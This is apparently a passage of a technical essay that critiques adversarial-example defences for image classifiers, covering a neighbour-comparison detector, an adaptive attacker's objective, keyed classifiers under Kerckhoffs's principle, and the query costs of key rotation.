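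The detector finds the known pictures most similar to the new one, once by a network's internal features and once by the rounded values. An adversarial change alters a picture's features a lot but its rounded values only a little, so the two sets of similar pictures no longer match. On CIFAR-10, the detector correctly classified pictures as clean or adversarial 97.8% of the time for PGD attacks and 97.6% for Square attacks.

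The paper's adaptive attacker, who has to guess the bits, looks for a picture x, close to the original x₀, that maximises

loss(x) − λ × average over guessed bits b of C(x, x₀; b)

The loss term rewards a wrong label, C measures how far the features and rounded values have moved, and λ sets the weight on avoiding detection. When the attacker used PGD to maximise this objective, the detection rate fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets.

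The secret may contribute little to the remaining protection. The paper's examples often use a factor of 10,000, and neighbouring primes below 10,000 are at most 36 apart. At that setting, a wrong guess changes a value by at most 0.0036, which is less than one step of brightness (1/255, or about 0.0039). An attacker who guessed every bit wrong would still have almost the same rounded picture. So most of the protection probably comes from comparing the two sets of neighbours, which needs no secret.

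This attacker also never sends a query. If a deployed system visibly rejects pictures, an attacker could test changes on the real detector, and its answers could reveal something about the bits.

### A replaceable secret or a delay

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defence to rely on a secret key that can be replaced. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, which defends against tampering with weights, follows this principle by assuming that the attacker knows the mechanism and all the deployed weights. But it must also assume that the attacker never sees the original model. The original model is therefore a second secret, and if it is public, it is much harder to replace than a key.

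The objection to keyed classifiers is that a secret key doesn't stop attackers from finding images that fool the classifier. A good cipher stays secure even after encrypting vast numbers of messages chosen by an attacker, whereas pixel shuffling failed within 2,000 queries per picture. The key only delays an attacker who can make that many queries, or who has the classifier's weights and some labelled pictures.

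Delaying attackers can be worthwhile if the defender can change keys faster than they can work. But retraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a new key takes 10 million classifications, enough for an attacker to make 5,000 adversarial examples at 2,000 queries each.
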